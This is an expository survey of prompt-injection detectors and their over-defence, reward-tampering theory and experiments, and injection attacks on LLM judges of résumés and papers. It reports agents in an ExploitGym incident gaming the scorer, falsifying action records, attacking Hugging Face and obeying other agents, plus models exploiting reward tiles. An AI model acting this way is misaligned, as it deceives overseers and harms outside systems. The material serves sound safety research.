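An injection detector is a filter for prompt injection, usually a small classifier that screens emails, web pages and tool results before the main model receives them. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, showed that many detectors react to individual words. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in known injections than in ordinary prompts, then had a language model and three people with security expertise narrow down the list. A language model then wrote 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three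 of these trigger words, and the researchers checked them by hand. They named the set NotInject, and called the tendency to flag such prompts *over-defence*. They also measured how many real injections each detector caught:

| Detector | Harmless NotInject prompts allowed | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 48.6% |
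| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu's own) | 87.3% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard caught the most injections, but it also blocked 336 of the 339 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect harmful content in general, blocked only one harmless prompt but missed 72% of the injections. Each would look like the best detector if judged on only one of these two error rates.

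Most of these errors come from a cruder fault than a strict use–mention confusion. The detector gives more weight to the presence of a word than to how it is used. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged a programmer's question about whether it was all right to ignore a warning, although the programmer was using the word "ignore" and not quoting a command. NotInject tests for this fault. A detector that has it will also flag quoted commands, since they contain the same words.

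Li and Liu reduced the problem by first giving their detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so each one that the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, and retrained the detector with these sentences added to its training data. The retrained detector allowed 87% of NotInject prompts, up from 64%, without catching a smaller share of injections. But the same language model had written the NotInject prompts from similar instructions, so the new training data closely resembled the test.

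The improvement didn't carry over well to agents. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors, including PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input. The harmless inputs were tool results from simulated tasks, produced by running the correct sequence of tool calls with no attacker and no language model. PIGuard gave the highest possible injection score to a banking tool's message, "Password updated." It flagged 29.5% of the harmless results, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, since one false alarm is enough to stop a task.

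"Password updated." contains no command, no quotation and no obvious trigger word. The problem seems to have been PIGuard's training data. When Liu set the threshold so that PIGuard flagged 1% of harmless texts, it caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark whose inputs it had been trained on, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, the benchmark with the banking task.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar text. Training on harmless examples that resembled attacks almost eliminated false alarms on test items of the same kind, but left many on harmless security-related text from public sources. One detector scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and still flagged about a third of the public texts. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors, and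 no threshold gave an F1 of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of those texts. They had chosen difficult texts, so false alarms should be rarer in normal operation.

Some detectors catch most injections and flag little harmless text, provided the inputs resemble their training data. One from Horizon-Labs, trained on the kind of text agents read, raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's harmless results. With the threshold set at 1% false alarms, it caught 82% of the injections there but only 38% of those in BIPIA. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) improved linear probes by pairing each attack in the training data with a better harmless example, either the same conversation minus the injection or harmless text in the same format. False alarms on the harmless look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%, and the probes still caught a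 median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications outside the training data, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and the threshold.

### When the text alone doesn't settle it

Better training can't remove every error, because the right verdict sometimes depends on who is reading the text and why. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) points out that a security agent may have a legitimate reason to analyse an injection, while a travel-planning agent should not follow the same one. Gupta and Tembey similarly count an attack as failed if the model merely quotes, describes, translates or warns about the injected command.

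Telling a filter what the agent is for can help. Copty and colleagues had a classifier sort requests into legitimate, out of scope, abusive and malicious. Its average F1 across the four groups was 45% with the agent's raw configuration and 79% with a structured profile of the agent's purpose and limits. But more context isn't always better. When Liu gave the detector Sheltron the user's request as well as the tool result, its false alarm rate on AgentDojo rose from 11% to 26%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this as an intended use.

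*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a more systematic test of these distinctions, with eight categories of difficult language. Most items come in pairs. For embedded commands, the user asks for a summary of a web page that tells the model to output the word BLUE in one item, and asks for BLUE directly in the other. For quotation, the user asks whether a quoted order is a command in one item, and gives the order in the other. For scope, the model must not output BLUE unless the next sentence requests it, and that sentence requests GREEN in one item and BLUE in the other. The remaining categories cover conflicting authorities, ambiguous references such as "the previous instruction", indirect requests, unclear policies and the interpretation of agents' records.

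The pilot was very small, with 18 items, three small models and 54 replies. Reynolds wrote the items and graded the replies. All three models handled the quotation pair correctly, but a single pair provides almost no evidence of how they handle quotation in general.

One model refused to disclose a secret code but repeated the code while explaining its refusal. In Reynolds's terms it had only mentioned the code, but anyone who read the reply would know it. So a filter that allowed every mention would also be wrong. Gligorić and colleagues raise a related worry about counterspeech, that people can disguise their own hostility as a report of someone else's.

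A filter tuned to catch every quoted command will also block people who discuss commands, including security researchers, teachers and anyone reporting an attack. Any measure of success therefore has to count both the real commands a filter misses and the harmless mentions it blocks. Reynolds counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both halves right. The same rule would work for filters, because one that blocks every text containing a command fails the quoted half of each pair, and one that blocks nothing fails the other half. The separation score is similarly two-sided.

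Paired tests don't show how many false alarms a filter will raise in practice for each attack it stops, because real injections are much rarer than harmless texts. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool results and ten contain injections. A detector that catches 82% of injections and flags 1% of harmless results would stop about eight attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. At PIGuard's false-alarm rate of 29.5%, it would raise nearly 3,000. If the detector relies on trigger words, the false alarms will mostly affect people whose work requires them to quote attacks.

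## Reward tampering: changing the record of success instead of succeeding

Prompt injection and over-eager filters both begin with a program misjudging a piece of text. Reward tampering doesn't require any text. The agent only needs a way to interfere with whatever awards its points, much as holding a match under a thermometer changes the reading. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) worked out when an agent has a reason to do this and how to design an agent that has no such reason.

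Most reward processes contain a *reward function*, usually a computer program that takes in information about the world and returns a number. An agent can tamper with the function itself or feed it false information. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run any code from inside the game, and a capable agent might tamper with the function by using this bug to set its own score. A self-driving car would be tampering with the inputs if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination instead of driving there. Specification gaming involves neither kind of tampering.

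### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid. The agent moves rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its intended task is to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. At each time step, it receives a reward that depends on what the goal area contains:

```
reward = θd × (number of diamonds) + θr × (number of rocks)
```

The reward function is meant to value diamonds at 1 (θd) and rocks at −1 (θr), but it starts with these values reversed. A user stands next to the agent's starting point and corrects both values if the agent walks over the user's tile. Each value also has its own tile in the grid, and the value flips between −1 and 1 whenever the agent steps on that tile. The designer relies on the agent not to walk round the user or step on the value tiles.

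The grid has one diamond and two rocks. Assuming that the goal area has room for all three, the possible rewards per time step are:

| Reward function | Diamond only | Both rocks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (diamonds −1, rocks +1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Intended (diamonds +1, rocks −1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| After tampering (both +1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The agent can earn at most 1 per step if it visits the user, 2 if it leaves the function as it is, and 3 if it avoids the user and flips the value of diamonds. A standard agent, which maximises its total observed reward, will therefore tamper and then push everything into the goal area. Its observed reward is 3 per step and its intended reward is −1.

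### Tracing the incentive

To analyse such cases, Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, lozenges for the rewards it is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one thing to another means that the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In the grid, two paths lead from the agent's first action to its next reward:

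```
action 1 → state 2 → reward 2
action 1 → values 2 → reward 2
```

Here "state 2" is the position of everything in the grid at time 2, and "values 2" is the pair θd and θr at that time. The designer wants the agent to earn its reward by moving objects (the upper path) rather than by tampering (the lower path).

An *instrumental goal* is something that an agent has reason to bring about because it leads to reward. The agent must be able to affect the thing, and the thing must affect the reward. An agent can therefore have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. Such a path doesn't prove that the goal exists, because an arrow shows only a possible effect. For example, if a reward function already gave every state the highest possible reward, the lower path would still be there, but the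 agent would gain nothing by using it.

The rule does not depend on how capable the agent is. Designers could instead try to keep the agent away from the reward process by isolating or encrypting it, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such barriers. They prefer to remove the agent's motive to tamper, which is represented in a diagram by removing arrows.

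### Judging the future by the present reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The program judges every future it considers by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF (reward function) optimisation*.

Suppose the agent is choosing its first action. Let *S*₂ be the state at time 2, Θ₂ the pair of values at time 2, and *f*(*S*₂, Θ₂) the reward that those values give to that state. If the last time step is *m*, the two kinds of agent maximise the expected value of different sums:

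```
standard agent:     f(S₂, Θ₂) + f(S₃, Θ₃) + ... + f(Sₘ, Θₘ)
current-RF agent:   f(S₂, Θ₁) + f(S₃, Θ₁) + ... + f(Sₘ, Θ₁)
```

Each term in the upper sum is an observed reward, *R̂*. The intended reward, *R*, would use the intended values at every step. The lower sum uses Θ₁ throughout, and the agent can't change Θ₁ because step 1 has already passed. Stepping on a value tile no longer helps, because the agent's current function scores all three objects at 1 and the two rocks at 2, whatever the tile does to later rewards. Removing the arrow from "values 2" to "reward 2" removes the tampering path.

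But a longer path may remain:

```
action 1 → values 2 → action 2 → state 3 → reward 3
```

The agent will choose its second action using whatever reward function it has by then. If it visits the user, it will later try to collect the diamond and clear away any rocks, which its present function scores at −1. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user, leaves the value tiles alone and collects rocks. The intended reward is then −2 per step, worse than the standard agent's. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too, because the agent has prevented a correction.

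The agent stops taking the longer path if it plans as though it will choose all its later actions by its present reward function, even though it won't. This removes the arrow from "values 2" to "action 2" in its planning. The agent then neither avoids the user nor touches the value tiles, and in the grid it ends up collecting the diamond as intended. But it has no reason to seek correction. It meets the user only because the user stands on the direct route from the starting tile to the rocks. If the user stood off to one side, the agent would presumably keep collecting rocks.

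This result needs two assumptions. First, the reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect it, the agent might gain by changing it, for example to persuade them that the agent would cooperate. Second, the reward must depend on the state of the world and not directly on the values. If the agent anticipates its own later choices, the result also requires that the values carry no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might tamper to learn from the user's reaction.

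*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a similar earlier result, that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. In the rocks example, the agent that avoids the user meets this condition, but its current function is wrong, so "harmless" may guarantee little. *The Veto Variable* concludes that such agents treat their own goals, and the people who set and enforce them, as part of the environment to shape.

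Another approach is to have the agent learn the intended values by treating what the user tells it as evidence about them. The agent then tries to maximise the reward those values would assign. In the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as it can and then collects the diamond. Its only motive for influencing what the user tells it is to make that information more informative. This is usually desirable, although Everitt and colleagues point out that it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. The designer also has to specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to the intended goal, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correct instruction.

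### The delusion box

None of this prevents an agent from feeding false observations to an unchanged reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Special tiles let the agent add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. There is only one real diamond, so moving it to the goal area earns 1 point per step. An agent that covers its whole view with fakes and walks to the goal area earns a point for every goal tile it can see, without moving a diamond. Current-RF optimisation doesn't prevent this, because the current reward function also counts the fakes.

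Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a general version of this problem. They gave idealised agents access to a *delusion box*, a device that can replace anything an agent observes with whatever the agent chooses. Their reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, and the highest possible reward is 1. Let *p* be the probability that the agent assigns to having such a box, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least *p*, since it yields a constant 1 if it exists. Honest work is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent assumes a perfect reward in a world without the box. The agent will therefore start using the box by the time that

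```
p > 1 / (2 − r)
```

This threshold is two-thirds when the average honest reward is 0.5, and about 91% when the reward is 0.9. The agent can become as sure as it needs to be by exploring its surroundings.

Ring and Orseau argue that two agents without a reward signal would also use the box. One has a goal defined by its observations, so it shows itself the observations that count as reaching the goal. The other aims to predict its observations correctly, so it replaces them with something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

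They then considered an environment that can alter the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can get the maximum reward for as long as its code survives. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. Even after tampering had given it the maximum reward, such an agent would still respond to threats to its code, so it would not be harmless.

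### Rewarding the inferred state of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that an agent can avoid the delusion box if its utility depends on a model of the world and not directly on its observations. In his example, he cares whether his dogs are happy, and when they are out of sight he judges this from his beliefs about them. Blocking his view of the dogs would make those beliefs less accurate without making the dogs happier.

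Hibbard's agent first infers a model *q* from its history *h* of actions and observations. It then considers each way *z* that the hidden part of the world might have developed, gives it a utility, and weights that by its probability:

```
u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)
```

In Hibbard's worked example, the world consists of three on–off variables, two of which the agent can see. The agent gets a utility of 1 when it correctly guesses the third and 0 when it doesn't. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them flips. The agent can overwrite its observations, but it would then have to rely on prediction, and after 69 steps it would have an even chance of having missed at least one random flip. As its estimates got worse, its expected utility would fall towards 0.5, the same as for random guessing. Hibbard proves that the agent chooses not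 to overwrite its observations.

The proof covers this example and not model-based agents in general. If the world had no random changes, an agent that had learned the rule could keep predicting correctly without observing anything, so it would have no reason to keep looking. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and hope that the description matches something in the model. Two years later, a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), conceded that the approach needs an accurate model, but argued that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious problems unrelated to delusion, like those of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

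Everitt and colleagues combine Hibbard's idea with current-RF optimisation. If *B*₂ is the agent's belief about the world at time 2, the agent maximises the expected value of

```
f(B₂, Θ₁) + f(B₃, Θ₁) + ... + f(Bₘ, Θ₁)
```

The reward function now receives beliefs instead of the view, which removes the direct arrow from the view to the reward. In the grid, the agent saw the real diamond before it taped anything to its lens, and it can always get its view back by adding a fifth fake, which clears the lens. Keeping track of the real diamond therefore helps a model predict future views, and a suitable reward function can give 1 for moving it and 0 for adding fakes.

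This remedy is only partial. The view still affects the beliefs, and the beliefs affect the reward, so there is still a path from action to reward through the view, and the diagram can't rule out tampering with the inputs. It can rule out a motive to corrupt the predictive model, provided that the model is private, the reward function is fixed, and the agent plans as though its present model will last.

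The reward function must read the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one would reward the opposite behaviour if used with the other. The observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether the agent has done the task.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a more basic objection, that some utility functions defined on the state of the world assign high utility to self-delusion. Suppose a designer assigns high utility to states in which the agent's camera shows diamonds. The camera is part of the world, so an agent with a perfectly accurate model would still tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. Defining utility on the state of the world instead of on observations helps only if the designer also specifies the right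 part of the world.

### Who is confused?

A standard agent that flips the value of diamonds to earn 3 instead of 2 hasn't made a mistake, because its objective is to maximise observed reward and it knows exactly what is in the goal area. Ring and Orseau say that an agent taking such a shortcut is, from its own perspective, "just doing its job". If anyone has mistaken a representation for its referent, it is the designer, who wanted diamonds in the goal area but wrote an objective about a number. The remedies change the objective so that it concerns the world instead of the record, since the agent has no false belief to correct.

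Current-RF optimisation is also loosely similar to quotation. The agent judges possible futures with its present reward function and treats its later reward functions only as facts about those futures, much as the witness's testimony reports the guard's order without issuing it. But a reward function isn't a name or an order, and the formula for the agent's objective, rather than anything like a quotation mark, keeps the later functions from being used to judge those futures.

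This all assumes that the agent is trying to maximise observed reward. Everitt and colleagues make this true by definition, since they call any agent that optimises a reward signal a reinforcement-learning agent. Some researchers doubt that training usually produces such an agent. In common training methods, the reward arrives after the agent has acted and determines how strongly training reinforces the computations behind the action. The agent need not represent the reward, let alone value it, just as children come to care about their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. On this view, calling reward the agent's goal is itself a mistake about representation, because it treats a tool of training as a description of what training produced.

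In a 1954 experiment, rats that could press a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres kept pressing it and neglected to eat, which seems to count against this view. The term *wireheading*, which many writers use for reward tampering, comes from that experiment. The rats had experienced the stimulation directly, however, while an agent that has never tampered during training has had no chance to learn that tampering increases its reward.

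Language models weaken the sceptics' argument in another way. A network that learns a game from scratch knows nothing about rewards at first, so it may have acquired other aims by the time it could discover what a reward is. A language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about how to please the grader, training can reinforce that reasoning from the start.

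"Pursuing reward" can also mean different things. One model might value the reward number itself and overwrite it when given the chance. Another might aim for whatever an intact grader would score highly, without valuing the number. A third might only have learned habits that scored well in the past. These models could behave identically until they had a chance to tamper. Their written reasoning may not show which is which, because "to get a high reward" can be shorthand for doing the task well.

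### Evidence from language models

In 2024 Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, then gave them the opportunity to rewrite their own reward functions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the models sometimes did so without being trained to. Neither further training against gaming nor training to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. However, it occurred in fewer than 1% of attempts, and only after a training sequence that might never arise naturally. The experiment shows that minor cheating can develop into reward tampering, but it provides little evidence that trained models generally tend to tamper, since these models rarely did so.

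Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested newer models on text versions of some well-known gridworlds. In one of these, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and a particular tile makes them all look watered. This is tampering with inputs, much like taping fake diamonds to a lens. The average results over 100 attempts were:

| Model | Observed reward | Intended reward |
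|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Three of the models earned far more observed reward than intended reward, which Çağatan and Zhao regard as consistent with exploiting the tile. But the prompts described only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, so the models didn't know that they were supposed to water tomatoes or how they would earn reward. A model that wandered onto the tile would produce a similar gap, whereas one that was deliberately exploiting it should have come much closer to 55.

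Another of Çağatan and Zhao's grids shows that a score is poor evidence of motive. One model scored well for not resisting an off switch, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an object to collect. They also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, which widened the gap between observed and intended reward. The training grids did not include the tomatoes, so this result has more to do with specification gaming than with reward tampering.

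An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides much more evidence of what agents will do to influence a score. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers had made some of the tasks impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and within hours they worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything.

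A flag is supposed to represent a successful break-in, but the agents could now produce one without breaking in. They expected this to fail, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to alter the scoring, falsify the records of their actions, or replace the target program with an easier one. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, altering the scoring would be tampering with the reward function, and falsifying the records would be tampering with its inputs. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

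METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, but didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. It found that 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it. This was the main motive for about 60, while for about 30 the main motive was to get task solutions or other agents' records. By 13 July, the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results of the agents' actions, and all the falsifications METR found were small tests. OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its systems after 13 July, and METR could not rule out that they found a general way to fool the scorer then.

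OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score just by submitting its forged flag.

Many of these agents concluded that their task was impossible but kept trying to get a pass, which counts against the idea that trained agents care only about doing the task. The incident doesn't show that they valued reward for its own sake, because an agent that wanted to appear successful would have acted the same way, and METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many of them believed that their own score was already lost, so they had little to lose, but an agent that valued only its own reward would still have had no reason to help.

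According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. He also says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the automatic scorer.

One part of the incident resembles prompt injection. Agents gave one another assignments, and 25 of the 100 agents that METR classified cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack. One agent, under pressure to sacrifice its own task, reasoned that it should "obey collective", although nobody had given the other agents any authority over it. This failure and the attempts to tamper with the scoring could each have happened without the other.

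The agents showed no sign of confusing a flag with a break-in when dealing with the scorer. They knew a forged flag was not a solution, and they put in so much effort because they expected the scorer to detect the difference. But OpenAI's actual scorer would have accepted the flag as proof.

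## Judges that take claims of quality for quality

A program could score an agent in ExploitGym just by checking whether the agent had submitted the right flag. Few tasks are so easy to score. No simple program can tell whether an essay is well argued or whether medical advice is sound, so developers rely on people or other language models to judge such work. Because these judges can understand what they read, they can also be influenced by it.

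### Where judgments enter training

A language model usually learns first to predict text of all kinds, in pre-training, and then from example conversations with good replies written by people or other models, in supervised fine-tuning. Judgments mostly come in after that. People choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. Since people can't compare every reply a model produces during training, many developers train a *reward model* to predict which reply people would choose, and use its predictions as the observed reward.

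A judge model can take the place of the people. It receives the prompt, the reply and a *rubric*, which is a written description of what to reward and what to penalise, and it returns a score. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a small model write eight replies to each prompt. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the training program turned the scores into rewards and compared them within the group:

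```
r = (score − 1) / 4
advantage = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)
```

Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If seven replies score 2 and one scores 5, the advantage is roughly 2.5 for the reply that scored 5 and −0.4 for each of the others. So if that reply got its 5 by misleading the judge, training strongly reinforces whatever misled the judge.

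Companies also use judge models outside training to compare models, moderate content and decide whether a draft needs another revision. Some employers and scientific reviewers use language models to assess applicants and papers.

### One answer, three undeserved scores

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a calendar that shows events in the wrong order, and says the time-zone code must be causing the bug. The bug is in the sorting code. The agent changes the time-zone code, runs no tests, and replies that the user was right, the bug is gone and every test passes. One of the files it submits contains a comment in which an outsider tells AI graders to award full marks.

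The calendar still doesn't work, so the answer deserves 1 out of 5. It could get 5 in three different ways:

| Judge's mistake | Why the answer gets 5 | What would expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the work | The judge carries out the comment | The score drops when someone deletes the comment |
| Believing the work | The judge accepts that every test passed | The score drops when the judge sees that no tests ran |
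| Rewarding agreement | The user enjoys being right and clicks thumbs-up | The score drops when the same fix comes with a polite disagreement |

The observed reward is 5 and the intended reward is 1 in every row, so the scores alone can't show which mistake the judge made.

### Commands inside the work

A prompt injection has succeeded when a judge obeys instructions in the work it is evaluating. Job applicants already attempt this. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a 2025 study at the jobs site Indeed, Akdemir and Levy found real résumés with instructions to AI systems in tiny white letters, which a human recruiter wouldn't notice. Indeed was considering using a language model to rate applicants against each of an employer's criteria, from 0 (the résumé contains no evidence) to 4.

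Akdemir and Levy wrote ten injections and added each one separately to the résumés in 50 applicant–job pairs, which had 485 criteria in total. They tested five OpenAI models with 24 defence and prompting set-ups (twelve prompts, each with two reply formats), for a total of 1,200 experiments. An injection succeeded if it produced a statistically significant reduction in the share of zeros. Averaged over the set-ups, the success rate was 0.8% for o4-mini, 9.6% for GPT-4.1, 20.8% for o3-mini, 48.7% for GPT-4.1 nano and 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. The set-up mattered about as much as the model. Without any warning about untrusted text, up to 54% of injections succeeded, compared with 4% in the best set-up, which put tags and warnings around the résumé.

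These percentages count experiments, not applicants. An experiment could count as a success after only a modest fall in the number of zeros, and the study didn't test whether anyone would have got an interview they didn't deserve. Four of the five models resisted all ten injections in their best set-up, but Akdemir and Levy identified the best of the 24 set-ups using results against those same ten injections, so a new injection might still work. Most of the injections also claimed that the applicant was well qualified, and some added a story of hardship, so the results mix obedience to instructions with belief in claims about the applicant.

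Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from reviewers who use language models. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences, with and without a hidden instruction to be favourable. Of the papers it had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash raised between 63% and 69% to at least 8 with it, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 raised between 0.3% and 4.9%. A single model's results could also vary widely between conferences. GPT-4o mini raised 94% of its low-scoring papers from one conference and 26% from another.

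A high score after an injection is weak evidence that the injection worked unless the judge would have given a low score without it. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple injections could raise acceptance rates to as high as 100%, but that many models already accepted more than 95% of papers without an injection. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with low-scoring papers, though for one lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, these made up less than 7% of the papers at each conference.

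*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used the same weakness to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but used them anyway. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper for a model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. They identified 795 reviews that broke the agreement, about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible.

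A person also checked each of these reviews to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just mentioning the hidden instruction. This use–mention check was needed because a careful reviewer might have quoted the two phrases to warn the organisers, and a simple search would have flagged that review along with those written by models that had obeyed the instruction.

NeurIPS, another large conference, later hid instructions in its papers too. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. ICML forbids authors to inject prompts but doesn't penalise prompts that only detect model-written reviews. Hidden text can be cheating or enforcement depending on who wrote it and why, and a reviewer may not be able to tell that from the text.

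A judge that obeys the work it is grading clearly makes a use–mention error. The judge grading the calendar has to read the outsider's comment and might reasonably quote it in a report, but its task gives the comment no authority over the score. The comment is also no evidence of whether the calendar works.

### Claims about the work

The agent's statement that every test passed is different, because it could be true and would then be relevant. Judges often have little other evidence. In an example from *GroundEval* (2026), an agent had to find out whether someone called Jamie had created a certain page in a company's shared documents. The agent answered that a colleague had created the relevant page, not Jamie. Two judge models, Kimi K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, saw only the question and this answer, and scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. A fixed scoring rule that used the record of the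 agent's actions gave it 0, because the agent had never made the necessary search. The judges couldn't have known this, but they were wrong to give a confident score to a claim they had no way to check.

False claims of success are common enough to matter beyond that single case. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) audited the saved records of agent benchmarks and found such claims in every band of scores. It also notes that a benchmark gives the same score to an agent that admits failure and one that fails but claims success. A judge that believes the claim gives the second agent a higher score. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that this inflates reported success rates and can lead developers to select worse models.

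Judges also respond to claims about who wrote an answer and when. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six older judge models 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing, all with invented labels. They then swapped the labels within each pair and measured how much the judges' choices changed. The judges tended to favour answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as a human's, and both over those labelled as a language model's. Date labels had a larger effect. When the label "new (2025)" moved from one factual answer to the other, GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer changed by 30 percentage points. With creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's rate changed by 71 points.

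The judges' written reasons almost never mentioned the supposed author, and GPT-4o's never mentioned the date. A judge's explanation is therefore a poor way to tell whether a label swayed it. Two models often mentioned the date when judging factual answers, but the label still changed their choices by more than 30 points.

An earlier judge's opinion can have a similar effect. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one version of the prompt, the judge also learned that the text was a revision and saw a failing score from an earlier round. The earlier scores were random, but the prompt presented them as genuine. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when shown an earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41,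 which cut the share of texts they passed by 22 and 14 percentage points.

The judges may not have been copying the number. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 went from almost always giving 5 to giving scores between 4 and 5, averaging 4.36, whether the earlier score was as low as 1.0 or as high as 3.9. The prompt also included the attempt number, so the judge may have been reacting to being told that the text had failed before, or to the extra information as a whole.

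Kapetanovic and colleagues found a more practical problem in records from a company that checks marketing messages against its rules. A weaker model had misclassified 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it classified the messages from scratch, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the old, wrong label. Seeing the first judge's label therefore roughly halved the number of mistakes caught by the second judge, which is there to catch them.

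It would be too strict to say that judges should never believe such claims. Suppose a share *p* of an agent's attempts succeed. Let *a* be the chance that it claims success after succeeding, and *b* the chance that it claims success after failing. Then the probability that an attempt succeeded, given that the agent says so, is

```
P(success | claim) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)
```

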